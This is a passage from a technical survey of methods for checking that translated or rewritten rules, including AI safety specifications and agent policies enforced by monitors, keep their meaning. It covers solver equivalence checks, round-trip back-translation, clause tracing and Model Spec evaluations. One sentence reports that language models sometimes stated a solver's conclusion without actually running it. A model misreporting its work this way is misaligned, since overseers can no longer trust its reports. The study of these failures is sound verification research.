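| 60 computer-generated assertions | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, no examples | 0.62 | 92% | 53% |
| 60 computer-generated assertions | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, three examples | 0.68 | 95% | 47% |
| Temporal logic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | not reported | 80% | 15% |
| Temporal logic | NeuroNL2LTL | not reported | 94% | 28% |

Adding examples raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's BLEU and compilation rate but lowered its equivalence rate. The drop is only four assertions out of 60, so it may be due to chance. Wan and colleagues' proposed method had the highest BLEU and the highest equivalence rate for every model and dataset, so BLEU can reflect a large improvement.

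The errors that Wan and colleagues found also explain why text scores miss so much. Between 50% and 64% of the wrong assertions involved one pair of operators, `|->` and `|=>`, which differ by a single character. With `|->`, the consequence must hold in the same clock cycle as the condition, and with `|=>`, it must hold in the next cycle.

### Running both versions on test cases

Tests compare what the two versions do, so harmless differences in wording don't matter. A failed test gives a specific case to look at. A pass covers only the cases someone chose. Two wrong translations passed both tests in the first table because neither test used a case that the reference forbids. Adding a test case with an unapproved deletion would catch both translations.

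The best measurement of how often this happens comes from database queries. A standard benchmark, BIRD, runs a model's query and a human-written reference query on one test database and compares the results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) took the queries that had passed and used a solver to search for other databases on which the results would differ. For the top-ranked of ten methods, the share of queries counted as correct fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, because 207 queries that had matched the reference on the test database didn't match it on another. The method dropped from first place to fourth.

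Tests can be more demanding if they include wrong answers that the rule should reject. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tested formal descriptions of small programs this way. Each description had to accept the correct output for a given input and reject altered outputs. A solver checked this, because some descriptions contain phrases such as "for every element" that a program can't simply run.

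One program was supposed to find the elements that two lists share. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the answer is 4 and 5. GPT-4's description required every element of the result to be in both lists, but it didn't require every shared element to be in the result, so it accepted 4 alone. The description needed implications in both directions but had only one, much like the confusion between "delete implies approved" and its reverse. Human reviewers had labelled the description strong, but Lahiri's check gave it a score of 0.6 out of 1.

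Tests can also be wrong. Some correct descriptions failed because the people who copied the tests had made mistakes, such as giving 25 as the cube of 5. The check had run on only 64 of the 153 descriptions when Lahiri published the results.

### Asking a solver for a disagreement

A solver removes the need to choose test cases. It takes a formula with unknowns and looks for values that make it true. To compare a reference R with a translation T, the checker asks for a case in which one is true and the other false:

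(R and not T) or (T and not R)

A case that satisfies this is a counterexample, where the two rules disagree. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the rules are equivalent.

For the running rule, R is "delete implies approved". With "unless" changed to "if", T is "approved implies not delete". The solver can work through each half of the question in turn:

1. R and not T. For T to be false, "approved" and "delete" must both be true. R is true in that case, so the solver has a counterexample: the agent deletes a file with approval. The reference allows this and the translation forbids it.
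2. T and not R. For R to be false, "delete" must be true and "approved" false. T is true in that case, so there is another counterexample: the agent deletes a file without approval. The translation allows what the reference was meant to prevent.

Now let T be "not approved implies not delete". T and R are each false only when "approved" is false and "delete" is true. No assignment of values makes one formula true and the other false, which proves that they are equivalent.

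If a rule depends on only two yes-or-no facts, a person could check all four cases by hand. Solvers are useful for larger rules because they can rule out whole groups of cases at once. Many solvers also handle numbers, dates and text. If the source requires an approval within the last 10 minutes and the translation says 100, a solver might return an approval that is 11 minutes old, which only the translation would accept.

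For rules about time, a counterexample is a sequence of events. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) treats two temporal formulas as equivalent if exactly the same sequences satisfy them, and checks this with the program Spot. If a translation changes "has approved" to "later approves", one counterexample is a deletion at step 1 followed by an approval at step 2.

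A solver can also fail to reach an answer. No program can decide equivalence for every pair of database queries, so Klopfenstein and colleagues searched only databases with at most five rows per table. Raising the limit beyond three rows revealed few more differences. Their program also reported no counterexample when it ran out of time or met an unsupported operation, as it did for about 5% of the queries. A certificate should therefore distinguish "proved equivalent" from "no difference found" and state any limit on the search.

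The solver can also raise false alarms, because its mathematical model of the query language may be imperfect. Klopfenstein and colleagues ran both queries on every database the solver returned and found that between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples were real, depending on the method. Running a counterexample through the actual software takes little time and removes most of this uncertainty.

### Strengthening, weakening and differences between policies

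Answering the two halves of the question separately shows which way the rule changed. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) uses this method for access policies, which specify who may do what with files and other resources in a cloud service.

| A case that only the source allows | A case that only the translation allows | Result |
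|---|---|---|
| none | none | equivalent |
| found | none | strengthening |
| none | found | weakening |
| found | found | some of each |

Suppose the source policy lets developers read files in "project-data/", but the translation lets them read anything whose name begins with "project-". The solver finds nothing that only the source allows, but it can return "project-payroll" as a case that only the translation allows, so the translation weakens the policy.

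A single counterexample doesn't show how far two policies differ. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers therefore built a tool that describes all the requests on which they disagree. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest task. Their tests also show that text similarity is a poor measure of whether policies are equivalent. In a round-trip check, reasoning models described 587 Amazon policies and rebuilt each one from its description. Embedding similarity between descriptions of the original and rebuilt policies averaged 90.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model, while the share of rebuilt policies equivalent to the originals ranged from 36.0% to 93.7%.

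Some benchmarks give partial credit when implication between the translated rule and the reference holds in only one direction, so their scores need careful reading. Wan and colleagues report a relaxed score that accepts an assertion if the reference implies it, which means an assertion weaker than the reference can pass. This standard raises Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score on the 60 assertions from 53% to 62% when the prompt contains no examples.

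A translated rule can get partial credit in FVEval even though it misses violations. In one example, an expert's assertion required that at most one of three signals be on at any time. GPT-4o's version ruled out only the case with all three on, so it would miss two signals on together. Kang and colleagues gave it partial credit and noted that GPT-4o's assertion implies the expert's. In fact, the expert's assertion implies GPT-4o's, which is weaker. Reporting the counterexample along with the direction of implication is safer, because a reader can check the case directly.

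The direction of a mismatch also helps to repair a translation. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes access policies and uses a solver to check them against limits that a reviewer has approved in small pieces. A floor is a set of requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling is the largest set it may allow. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album with the band and a producer, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers removed the embargo rule from a correct policy, the solver returned a case in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. The system then gives the language model this case and tells it that its policy is too permissive.

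On 100 policy-writing tasks, GPT-5.5 met every limit on 85 in one attempt. It succeeded on 94 when it could retry with the solver's ordinary error messages, and on all 100 when the messages showed the direction of the error.

A floor and a ceiling can also allow for ambiguity. On the strict reading of "unless", the running rule leaves approved deletions to other rules, so a policy that blocks some of them isn't necessarily wrong. Leaving those deletions between the floor and the ceiling avoids the false alarm that requiring equivalence with one exact formula would produce. Where the source lists every permitted case, the floor and ceiling coincide and the check becomes a test of equivalence.

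On 200 test requirements with known correct policies, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy for 178. The same language model without AutoCedar did so for 132, so about a third of its policies were wrong even though it had been given the right vocabulary.

### When proved equivalence proves too much

For mathematical statements, a proof that two formulas imply each other can be worthless as evidence that they mean the same thing. "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are both true theorems, so each implies the other in ordinary logic, where an implication with a true second part is always true. A program that can prove both theorems can therefore prove them equivalent, even though they are unrelated. A program that can prove more theorems will accept more of these unrelated pairs.

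Li and colleagues asked GPT 5.6 Sol to prove, in the proof-checking language Lean, that the two statements in each pair implied each other. In 104 pairs, the statements had different meanings. The model still produced valid proofs in both directions for 43 of these pairs with one prompt and 45 with another, out of four prompts tested.

SemantEq accepts a proof only if it turns one statement into the other through permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation from Lean's mathematical library, or changing variables. It also checks whether the proof actually used the other statement. This audit rejected all 104 pairs and accepted 330 of 407 equivalent ones with the best prompt.

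SemantEq can also search for proofs without a language model. On 1,303 pairs, every pair it accepted was equivalent, but it found only 65.6% of the equivalent pairs. BEq+, a similar check from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), found 61.8%, and 95.8% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. The 65.6% is probably too high. Li and colleagues changed 102 labels from equivalent to non-equivalent, and they reviewed 88 of those pairs because their own programs had failed to confirm them. With the original labels, SemantEq found 51.4% but still did better than BEq+. With either set of labels, it rejects at least a third of correct translations, so a rejection means only that it found no acceptable proof.

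Ordinary rules are mostly safe from this problem because an agent can break them. "Delete implies approved" isn't a theorem, so a solver can't prove it without using the translation. The problem returns if the checker gives the solver assumptions about the system. For example, if one assumption is that the agent has no tool for deleting files, no deletion can occur, so the correct rule and its "if" version never disagree, and the solver reports that they are equivalent. If someone later adds a deletion tool, the certificate no longer holds. The comparison should leave out assumptions about how the system will behave, or the certificate should list them.

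### A wrong reference or a misleading term

An equivalence check only shows that a translation agrees with its reference. As Li and colleagues point out, a translation that repeats a mistake from the reference still passes.

Errors in references are common enough to matter. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 queries that had passed the benchmark's test but differed from the reference on another database. The reference was wrong in more than half of these cases, the generated query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The human-written reference query was supposed to exclude two codes from the results but excluded only one because of a misplaced "or". Both queries returned the same date of birth on the test database, so the mistake went unnoticed until the solver found a database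 where they differed.

On 36 questions, all ten methods passed the test but disagreed with the reference elsewhere. The reference was wrong in 31 of them, the question was ambiguous in three, and the generated queries were wrong in two. When several translations disagree with a reference, it makes sense to reread the reference first. Agreement among the translations doesn't prove the reference wrong, because language models often make the same mistakes.

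The terms in a formula can be wrong even if its logic is right. AutoCedar's designers give an example from the album policy, which lets band members download tracks. A translator could record each user's role as text and let anyone whose role is "band member" download the album, including members of other bands. If the reference and the translation both use this definition, a solver reports that they are equivalent, and Vatsa, Shome and colleagues note that no later check can catch the mistake. Someone has to review the definitions before comparing the formulas.

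Vague terms can even make a translation look more complete. In a test on requirements for a medical records system, policies written directly by a language model could express 189 of 208 access requests, while AutoCedar's policies could express 181. But the language model used broad categories that blurred important distinctions, so its policies decided only 51 of the 189 requests correctly, compared with 179 of 181 for AutoCedar's policies.

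According to *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), translation systems had near-perfect scores on existing tests because those tests didn't check whether the terms matched anything in a real system. *GinSign* (2025) measured the effect on an earlier system, Lang2LTL, which produced logically equivalent formulas in 100% of cases when the terms were placeholders. When each term also had to refer to the right object or action, its score fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue, and 38.8% for a warehouse.

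The opposite problem arises when two correct formulas use different names. A solver treats "approved" and "user_consented" as unrelated facts, so it reports that the formulas disagree. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives this as one reason for using a language-model judge instead of a formal check on formulas that don't match the reference exactly. But using a judge brings back its weaknesses. For a safety specification, it is better to have a person match the names first and then run the solver. The person needs to check what sets each value in the software, since a field called "approved" might record the user's consent to this deletion or to anything during the session.

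## Checking a formal rule when no reference exists

Most rules have no trusted formal version, since there would usually be little reason to translate a rule that already had one. A solver can't process English, so without a formal reference it has nothing to compare the new formula with. The usual workaround is to translate the formula back into English.

### Back-translation and the round trip

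In back-translation, a person, a template or a language model turns the formula into an English sentence that states what it requires. For "delete implies approved", a good back-translation is "The agent may delete a file only if the user has approved the deletion." A person or a model then compares this sentence with the source rule. People who can't read logic can check a formula this way, but they are again comparing two English texts. A model doing the comparison can make the same mistakes as any other entailment model or judge.

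A round trip replaces that comparison with one that a solver can do:

1. Formalise the source rule.
2. Translate the formula back into English.
3. Formalise the new English sentence.
4. Ask a solver whether the two formulas ever give different verdicts.

If the two formulas disagree, at least one of the three translations changed the meaning, but not necessarily the first. Suppose the first formula is correct, but step 2 produces "The agent deletes a file if the user has approved the deletion." Step 3 then gives "approved implies delete", and the solver finds a disagreement. The check fails even though the first formula, the only one anybody will use, was correct.

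### A test on Texas statutes

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) ran round trips on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each did all three translations, in separate calls with no shared memory. Both formulas had to use a fixed vocabulary for each subject, so the solver wouldn't treat a different name as a different meaning.

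When the two formulas disagreed, a model read both English texts and both formulas and identified the first step that had lost meaning. The translating model then redid that step and the ones after it, for up to three rounds. The table shows the share of rules that passed.

| Rules | Translating model | Before repair | After repair, same model diagnosing | After repair, Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
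| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at diagnosing which step had failed. It picked the first step in 83% of the traffic rounds and 97% of the wildlife rounds, mostly because the prompt included an instruction to examine the steps in order and stop at the first failure. Without that instruction, the figures were 9% and 16%.

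A higher pass rate is useful only if the formulas that pass are faithful. To estimate faithfulness, Amrollahi and colleagues had an entailment model compare each source rule with its back-translation, and counted a rule as drifting if the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory. Over 14 combinations of subject, model and repair method, 16.2% of passing rules drifted, compared with 28.7% of failing ones. The 1,585 pooled results count the same 227 rules many times, so they are weaker evidence than 1,585 independent results would be. But failing rules drifted more often in every combination, and also before any repair (24.1% of failing rules against 15.1% of passing ones).

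Repair did not appear to make a pass less trustworthy, even though it retries until the formulas agree. After diagnosis and repair by the same model, 57 of the 378 passing results drifted, again 15.1%.

This measure of drift does not count back-translations that the entailment model labelled as weaker than their source, although such errors matter for a safety specification. The label applied to 10.7% of passing rules and 9.7% of failing ones, so the round trip gave no warning of a weakened rule. The labels are noisy, however. For example, the model often labelled accurate but wordy back-translations as "strengthened".

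A small human study gives more direct evidence. One author with formal-methods training compared 25 of Claude's formulas with their source rules without seeing the solver's verdicts.

| Round trip | Faithful | One detail wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 13 | 1 |
| Failed | 8 | 3 |

None of the 25 formulas badly distorted its rule, but "one detail" could mean a bound, a qualifier or the scope, and any of these can change what a rule allows. Most of the failures were false alarms. The difference between the two groups may also be due to chance. If four flawed formulas were distributed at random among the 25, at most one would fall in the passing group about 21% of the time.

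### Exceptions that came back inverted

Amrollahi and colleagues also tried repairing a random step and starting the whole round trip again. For 26 rules, none of the three methods brought at least one of the models to agreement. These rules had four recurring difficulties:

- The vocabulary lacked a necessary term, so the two formalisations used different substitutes.
- The rule had nested conditions, and the two formulas arranged the "and" and "or" differently.
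- A numerical limit depended on another quantity, and the translations often dropped the dependency.
- The rule had an exception that suspended a duty.

Exceptions are the most worrying case for safety rules. The back-translator turned the exception into a positive statement, and the next step encoded the inverted meaning. Suppose a rule says that the agent must log every deletion except those of temporary files. The agent may then choose whether to log deletions of temporary files. A back-translator might write "Deletions of temporary files go unlogged", which the next step could formalise as "temporary implies not logged", turning the exemption into a ban on logging them.

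The solver detects this kind of disagreement, so the rule doesn't pass straight away, but the repair can introduce an error. If the diagnosing model wrongly identifies the first step as faulty, the translating model rewrites a correct formula. The process then stops as soon as the two formulas agree, even if they are wrong. In the human study, the system and the human reader identified the same faulty step for only seven of the 11 failing rules. A person should therefore read the first formula of any rule with an exception before a model tries to repair it.

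### Why a dropped condition survives the round trip

The round trip has a more basic weakness, which the running rule makes easy to see.

| First formula | Back-translation | Second formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete implies approved (correct) | "The agent may delete a file only if the user has approved the deletion." | delete implies approved | pass |
| not delete (exception lost) | "The agent must not delete a file." | not delete | pass |
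| approved implies not delete (the "if" version) | "The agent must not delete a file if the user has approved the deletion." | approved implies not delete | pass |
| not delete (exception lost) | "The agent must not delete a file without approval." | delete implies approved | fail |

In the second and third rows, the later steps accurately translated a wrong rule into English and back. No step after step 1 uses the source, so the solver only confirms that the formula kept its meaning through two more translations. In the last row, the check catches the lost exception only because the back-translator mistakenly substituted a more sensible rule. With a more accurate back-translator, the check would have missed the error.

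Suppose 90 of 100 first formulas are correct, and steps 2 and 3 preserve the meaning 80% of the time whether or not the first formula is correct. Then 72 correct formulas and 8 wrong ones pass, so 90% of the passing formulas are correct, the same share as before the check.

The Texas results look somewhat better than that, probably because a confusing rule causes trouble at every step. If the model misreads such a rule once, it may well produce something different the next time. But a short exception dropped from a simple sentence may cause no further trouble. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can pass when the first formula has lost a condition.

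Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, found that a round trip hardly separated right formulas from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.578, where guessing gives 0.5. They used 488 formulas, of which 184 ran without errors and gave the same overall solver result as a reference formula but weren't equivalent to it. Reversing a "greater than" sign can produce such a formula.

### Hiding the source from the back-translator

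To find a lost condition, the checker has to compare the back-translation with the source. This works only if the back-translation describes the formula as written. A model that sees the source while back-translating may instead describe what the formula was supposed to mean, and could add "without approval" to a formula that contains only "not delete".

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses source-blind back-translation to prevent this. The system it describes translates written policies into formal rules that a monitor enforces on AI agents. The back-translator gets one formal rule and a clause identifier, describes the rule, and then compares its description with the source. The paper doesn't report how many errors back-translation finds by itself.

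Even with the source hidden, the words "delete" and "approved" suggest a familiar policy, and a model might write down that policy regardless of the implication's direction. In the Texas study, the back-translations tended to copy the names in the vocabulary word for word, so a misleading name can carry over too.

A fixed template removes the guessing because it always turns "A implies B" into "If A, then B", even if the result is absurd. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a commercial service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that shows reviewers formal policies in this kind of English to avoid content invented by a language model. Template sentences become clumsy when a rule has several nested conditions, but a reviewer can trust that a condition missing from the English is also missing from the formula.

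### Tracing clauses in both directions

Palumbo and colleagues require a translated policy to have coverage and faithfulness. Coverage means that every requirement in the source has at least one formal rule representing it. Faithfulness means that the source justifies every formal rule. Their system first splits the policy into numbered requirements, and each formal rule must cite the requirement it came from. Missing citations point to requirements that may have been lost or rules that may have been invented. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the company's service also links each extracted rule to statements in the source and reports scores for coverage and accuracy.

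The links need to connect the formula to individual conditions in the rule. If the whole rule in the running example counts as requirement 1, the formula "not delete" can cite requirement 1, and tracing finds no gap in either direction even though the formula omits the approval exception. Giving the exception its own number lets tracing find the omission, because nothing in the formula corresponds to that number. The judgment about meaning should still cover the complete rule.

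Tracing the formula back to the source can reveal assumptions that the translator added. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five language models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic. One clause said only that a party must return materials on request, but the formal version added permissions and a clause about obligations that survive the agreement. The study doesn't count how often this happened. With the real solver, between 1.1% and 12.6% of all test items, depending on the model, were wrongly classed as following from the contract, and added assumptions are one possible cause.

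A round-trip check can miss added assumptions as easily as dropped conditions. Suppose a translator adds "the user has approved every deletion in the project folder" to the running rule. An accurate back-translator will include that assumption, and the next step will formalise it again. Tracing should flag it because no clause in the source supports it.

Banning all added assumptions would be too strict, because legal text relies on many unstated ones. The prompt in this study asked the models to write such assumptions out. People also disagree about which ones are needed. Two annotators gave the same label to 81% of the items, and most of their disagreements were about whether the contract text was enough to support a conclusion. The translator should therefore list each added assumption separately, so that a person can accept or reject it.

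The same study also found that when models had to classify a statement by running a solver, they sometimes reported a conclusion without running the code, and the real solver gave a different answer. The rate ranged from 15.3% for the best model to 52.5% for the worst. A certificate should therefore be based on the solver's own output, never on a model's report of it.

### Five policies that passed and still failed

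Palumbo and colleagues tested their full set of translation checks by translating an airline's customer-service policy five times. They revised each version until it agreed with a language-model judge on every decision in a set of recorded conversations, except where they found the judge's label wrong. They then ran each version 15 times on three new tasks. Two versions succeeded every time, and the other three succeeded in 14, 13 and 10 runs.

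Seven of the eight failures were cancellations that the policy should have allowed. The translated rules required every customer to give a reason, or required the latest message to confirm the cancellation. In the source, a reason mattered only when the customer's right to cancel came from travel insurance. The translation strengthened the rule by turning one of several ways to qualify into a condition for everyone.

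The recorded conversations couldn't reveal this error because they contained only three decisions about cancellations, and the judge had labelled all three as violations. A rule that blocked every cancellation would have matched all three labels. The same model was also both judge and translator, so a shared misreading would not have caused a disagreement. The process included tracing and source-blind back-translation, but they didn't stop the error either.

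### Planted errors in access rules

Planting errors in rules shows how many of them a check can find. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, used planted errors to test a check on rules about who may see or change records in a hospital system, a course-registration system and a conference system. A template turns each formal rule into an English sentence. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then compares that sentence with the source sentence and the two sentences before the source, and judges whether the source states the rule.

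In the main test, 120 permissions covered more than their source allowed. For example, a rule might give access to the whole patient record where the source mentioned only the patient's medical identifier. The check found 109 of them (90.8%) and flagged 2.3% of 610 correct permissions. Tests of the policy's structure alone found only 11, because a rule that is too broad can still have the right form. Habib and colleagues also planted five other kinds of error:

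| Planted error | Cases | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and prohibition swapped | 120 | 100% |
| Wrong response to an event | 50 | 100% |
| Wrong resource | 120 | 98.3% |
| Wrong actor | 120 | 95.0% |
| Permission too broad | 120 | 90.8% |
| Wrong action | 120 | 86.7% |

False alarms were more common for other kinds of rule. The check flagged 2 of 23 correct prohibitions and 15 of 58 rules about what the system must do after an event, though many of those 15 seem to have contained real mistakes.

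None of the planted errors was a dropped condition, which matters because the check missed most of the dropped conditions among the translator's real errors. Habib and colleagues ran the translator on 714 sentences and found 31 errors. The check, helped by five simple tests that use no language model, sent 75 sentences to a reviewer, including 26 of the 31 with errors. Four of the 31 errors were dropped conditions, and the check missed three of them. It missed only two of the other 27.

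The judge's instructions probably contributed, because they covered whether the source stated the rule and whether the resource was too broad or too narrow, but apparently not whether every condition was still there. A judge could therefore accept "Students can register" as something stated by "Students can register until registration closes." Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but anyone who uses this kind of check for safety rules should test it on rules with exceptions deliberately removed and ask the judge directly about conditions.

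Conditions can also disappear after the check. The software that enforced these policies couldn't evaluate conditions, so the first export kept them only as comments. As a result, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) applied at all times, even though the formal rules were correct. A stricter export left out conditional permissions, which denied access until another program had checked the condition. The final comparison should use the version that the machine runs.

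### Translating the source more than once

Another approach is to formalise the source several times and compare the results. Unlike the second formula in a round trip, each of these formulas comes directly from the source. If one is "not delete" and another is "delete implies approved", the solver returns an approved deletion as a case where the two disagree, and a person can see which formula omitted the exception. The check misses the error only if every translation contains it.

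Singh and colleagues scored formulas by agreement among five samples from a model and got an AUROC of 0.863. They used a different set of 950 formulas, so the result isn't directly comparable with the round trip's 0.578, but the gap is large.

The AWS service uses three models, though only for part of the job. It checks a chatbot's answers against a formal policy. Each model translates the answer into logic, and a solver compares the translations. An and colleagues tested this on 563 answers, three times each:

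| Translations per answer | Wrong approvals | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27 | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three, all in agreement | 10 | 14.9% | 5.6% |

An and colleagues describe this as an increase in soundness from 98.4% to 99.4%. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a program that approved nothing would score 100%. The last column is more informative for a certificate. Requiring agreement removed most of the wrong approvals but also nearly half of the right ones, so an approval became only a little more reliable.

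The three models also share one formal policy, which the service creates once and people then review. If that policy lacks an exception, the verdict can be wrong even when all three models translate an answer perfectly. This nearly happened with an airline's refund rules. An early section said that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated got no refund, and a later one listed exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline had refused to board. The first formal version included both rules without connecting them, and the solver reported a contradiction. If the translator had missed the later section, the solver would have found no contradiction. Reviewing and correcting the policy took several hours. On 62 test items, the corrections removed both wrong approvals and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5%.

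Disagreement doesn't always mean a translation is wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that an ambiguous sentence may not have a single correct formula. For example, two translators may choose different readings of "unless" in the running rule. The solver will find the difference, but someone responsible for the rule has to decide which reading is right.

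Singh and colleagues also trained a model to check a formula directly against its source. They trained it on formulas that a solver had already compared with references, so it doesn't need a reference in use. Its AUROC was 0.961 on the 950 formulas, and 0.955 on those whose source problems hadn't appeared in its training data. At the standard cutoff, it flagged 81% of the wrong formulas. On six collections written in other styles, its AUROC ranged from 0.964 down to 0.642, so a team would have to test the model on their own kind of rule before relying on it.

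### How independent do the steps need to be?

How strict the check must be depends on how often the translator makes mistakes. With 50 rules and an error rate of 10%, an average of five formulas will be wrong. To keep the average number of false certificates below 0.1, the check must pass fewer than 2% of wrong formulas.

No study here comes close to showing that. Habib and colleagues' check missed 5 of 31 real errors. At that rate, it would wrongly certify an average of about 0.8 of the five wrong formulas among the 50 rules. A round trip with accurate later steps would wrongly certify nearly all five.

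Separate calls to the same model still share its biases, so Habib and colleagues measured how much a different model family helped. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the check missed seven of the 31 errors, compared with five for Qwen. If the misses had been independent, the two judges would have had about one in common (5 × 7 / 31 ≈ 1.1), but they had four. gpt-oss-20b therefore caught only one of the five errors that Qwen missed, though the numbers are small and both versions of the check used the same five simple tests.

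Singh and colleagues saw a similar pattern with three Claude models. On 70 formulas that weren't equivalent to their references, the models agreed with one another 75.7% of the time, but their majority verdict matched the solver's on only 49%. Some of the disagreement with the solver was reasonable, because a few references had left out something from the source. Even so, three votes from one model family shouldn't count as three independent checks.

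Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another model. In Habib and colleagues' test, the most common real error was that the translator recorded a permission or duty only as a fact about where an item belonged, which left the judge with no rule to read. One of the simple tests looked for phrases such as "is shown" and "is provided with" in sentences where this had happened. It flagged 11 sentences, and 10 were errors. A similar program could look for "unless", "except" and "only if" in the source and flag any formula that has no matching condition. It would miss exceptions phrased differently and couldn't tell whether a condition was the right way round, but it wouldn't miss an "unless" because the rest of the sentence sounded right.

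## A procedure for certifying a transcribed safety specification

No single check is reliable enough to certify a rewritten safety specification. A certificate can still be useful if it rests on several checks, someone has measured how often those checks miss errors, and a person has settled the doubtful clauses. The procedure has nine steps.

An invented example, with made-up figures, illustrates each step of this procedure. A company has a 200-clause policy for an AI agent that looks after its servers, and a language model has rewritten the policy as a shorter system prompt in plain English.

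### How AI developers rewrite their own specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, and both turn parts of these documents into instructions for grading models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the most careful check of this step. OpenAI's team picked 225 important clauses of its Model Spec and wrote 596 test conversations for them with the help of models such as GPT-5. Each conversation has a short rubric that a grading model uses to judge compliance. In one conversation, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Under the rubric, the model complies only if it answers with one haiku.

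Researchers read every rubric. They also wrote hypothetical responses to each conversation, had people label them as compliant or not, and tested whether the rubric led to the same verdicts. When it didn't, someone worked out whether the rubric, the grading model or the human label was wrong. Guo and Wolfe don't report how often this happened, so an outsider can't estimate how many bad rubrics remain. The grading model also receives the whole Model Spec, which should limit the harm from a rubric that omits something.

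In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a similar exercise with Claude's constitution. The company chose 40 areas of the document and briefed an investigator model on each one. The investigator produced about 1,000 conversations, and another model graded them on 15 dimensions, using passages from the constitution and short guidance on how to apply them. Anthropic says the dimensions don't cover the whole constitution. Its account doesn't mention checking the briefs or the guidance against the constitution. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence, but such a score would be wrong if the guidance had dropped an exception, and the error wouldn't be visible in the score.

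In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process. Qwen 3.6-27B wrote training tasks and rubrics from a specification, checked them against the specification, and revised the ones that failed. The checking and revision reduced the trained model's rate of misaligned behavior on one benchmark from 20.3% to 9.0%. But the check tests whether a rubric is consistent with the specification, and a rubric can be consistent with it while leaving out a condition. Another limitation is that the same model wrote and checked the rubrics.

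Using the original wording as the rubric avoids transcription errors but not problems in the source. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave judges the exact text of each statement. One OpenAI statement required the assistant to help prevent imminent harm but offer only generic advice and a disclaimer. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though it could have saved the person's life.

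Companies that moderate online content often put their policies straight into a prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that it is hard to verify whether a prompt conveys what the policy means, so people usually compare the model's decisions with human labels instead. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that these prompts aren't stable enough to rely on without thorough evaluation and other controls. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that decides cases without a policy prompt, by finding similar past cases and taking a vote of their labels. Changing the policy then means relabeling the past cases, which is also a transcription and has to be done correctly.

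### Steps 1 and 2: fix the source and list its clauses

The checker first decides which text has authority. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that it has final authority and that the company's other guidance should agree with it. Many organisations state the same rule slightly differently in a policy, a training guide and a frequently-asked-questions page, and nobody has decided which takes precedence. The version matters just as much, because companies revise these documents. The checker should record the source's date and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The usual sign of failure is that a transcribed rule matches an older version better than the current one.

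In the second step, the checker splits the source into numbered clauses and fills in the same fields for each. One example of why this is useful is the clause in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) on whether customization, personalization and localization may override the document's principles.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Party | OpenAI |
| Duty or permission | prohibition ("should never") |
| Action | letting customization, personalization or localization override a principle |
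| Condition | none |
| Exception | "except as it relates to legal compliance" |
| Scope | OpenAI's own consumer products, including ChatGPT |
| Threshold | principles above the "guideline" level |
| Cross-reference | the definition of the levels |

The clause's scope comes from the sentence that introduces the list, so a program that copied each bullet point separately would lose it. The exception is unclear because it comes straight after "localization" and could apply to that word alone or to all three. Two good transcriptions could differ on this, and a checker would have no basis for failing either until OpenAI chose a reading.

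Habib and colleagues used a similar template for access rules. They added fields for conditions and for the strength of a rule after finding sample sentences that didn't fit. Their template still can't represent quantities, so the table has a row for thresholds. Trying the template on about 20 varied clauses first is an easy way to find missing fields.

Each inventory entry should keep every word that narrows a rule, because an entry that is too broad makes every later comparison with it too lenient. In the reference data that Habib and colleagues used, the sentence "patients can view their upcoming appointments" had the label "appointment", which would also cover past appointments. They found 18 such labels among 714 sentences.

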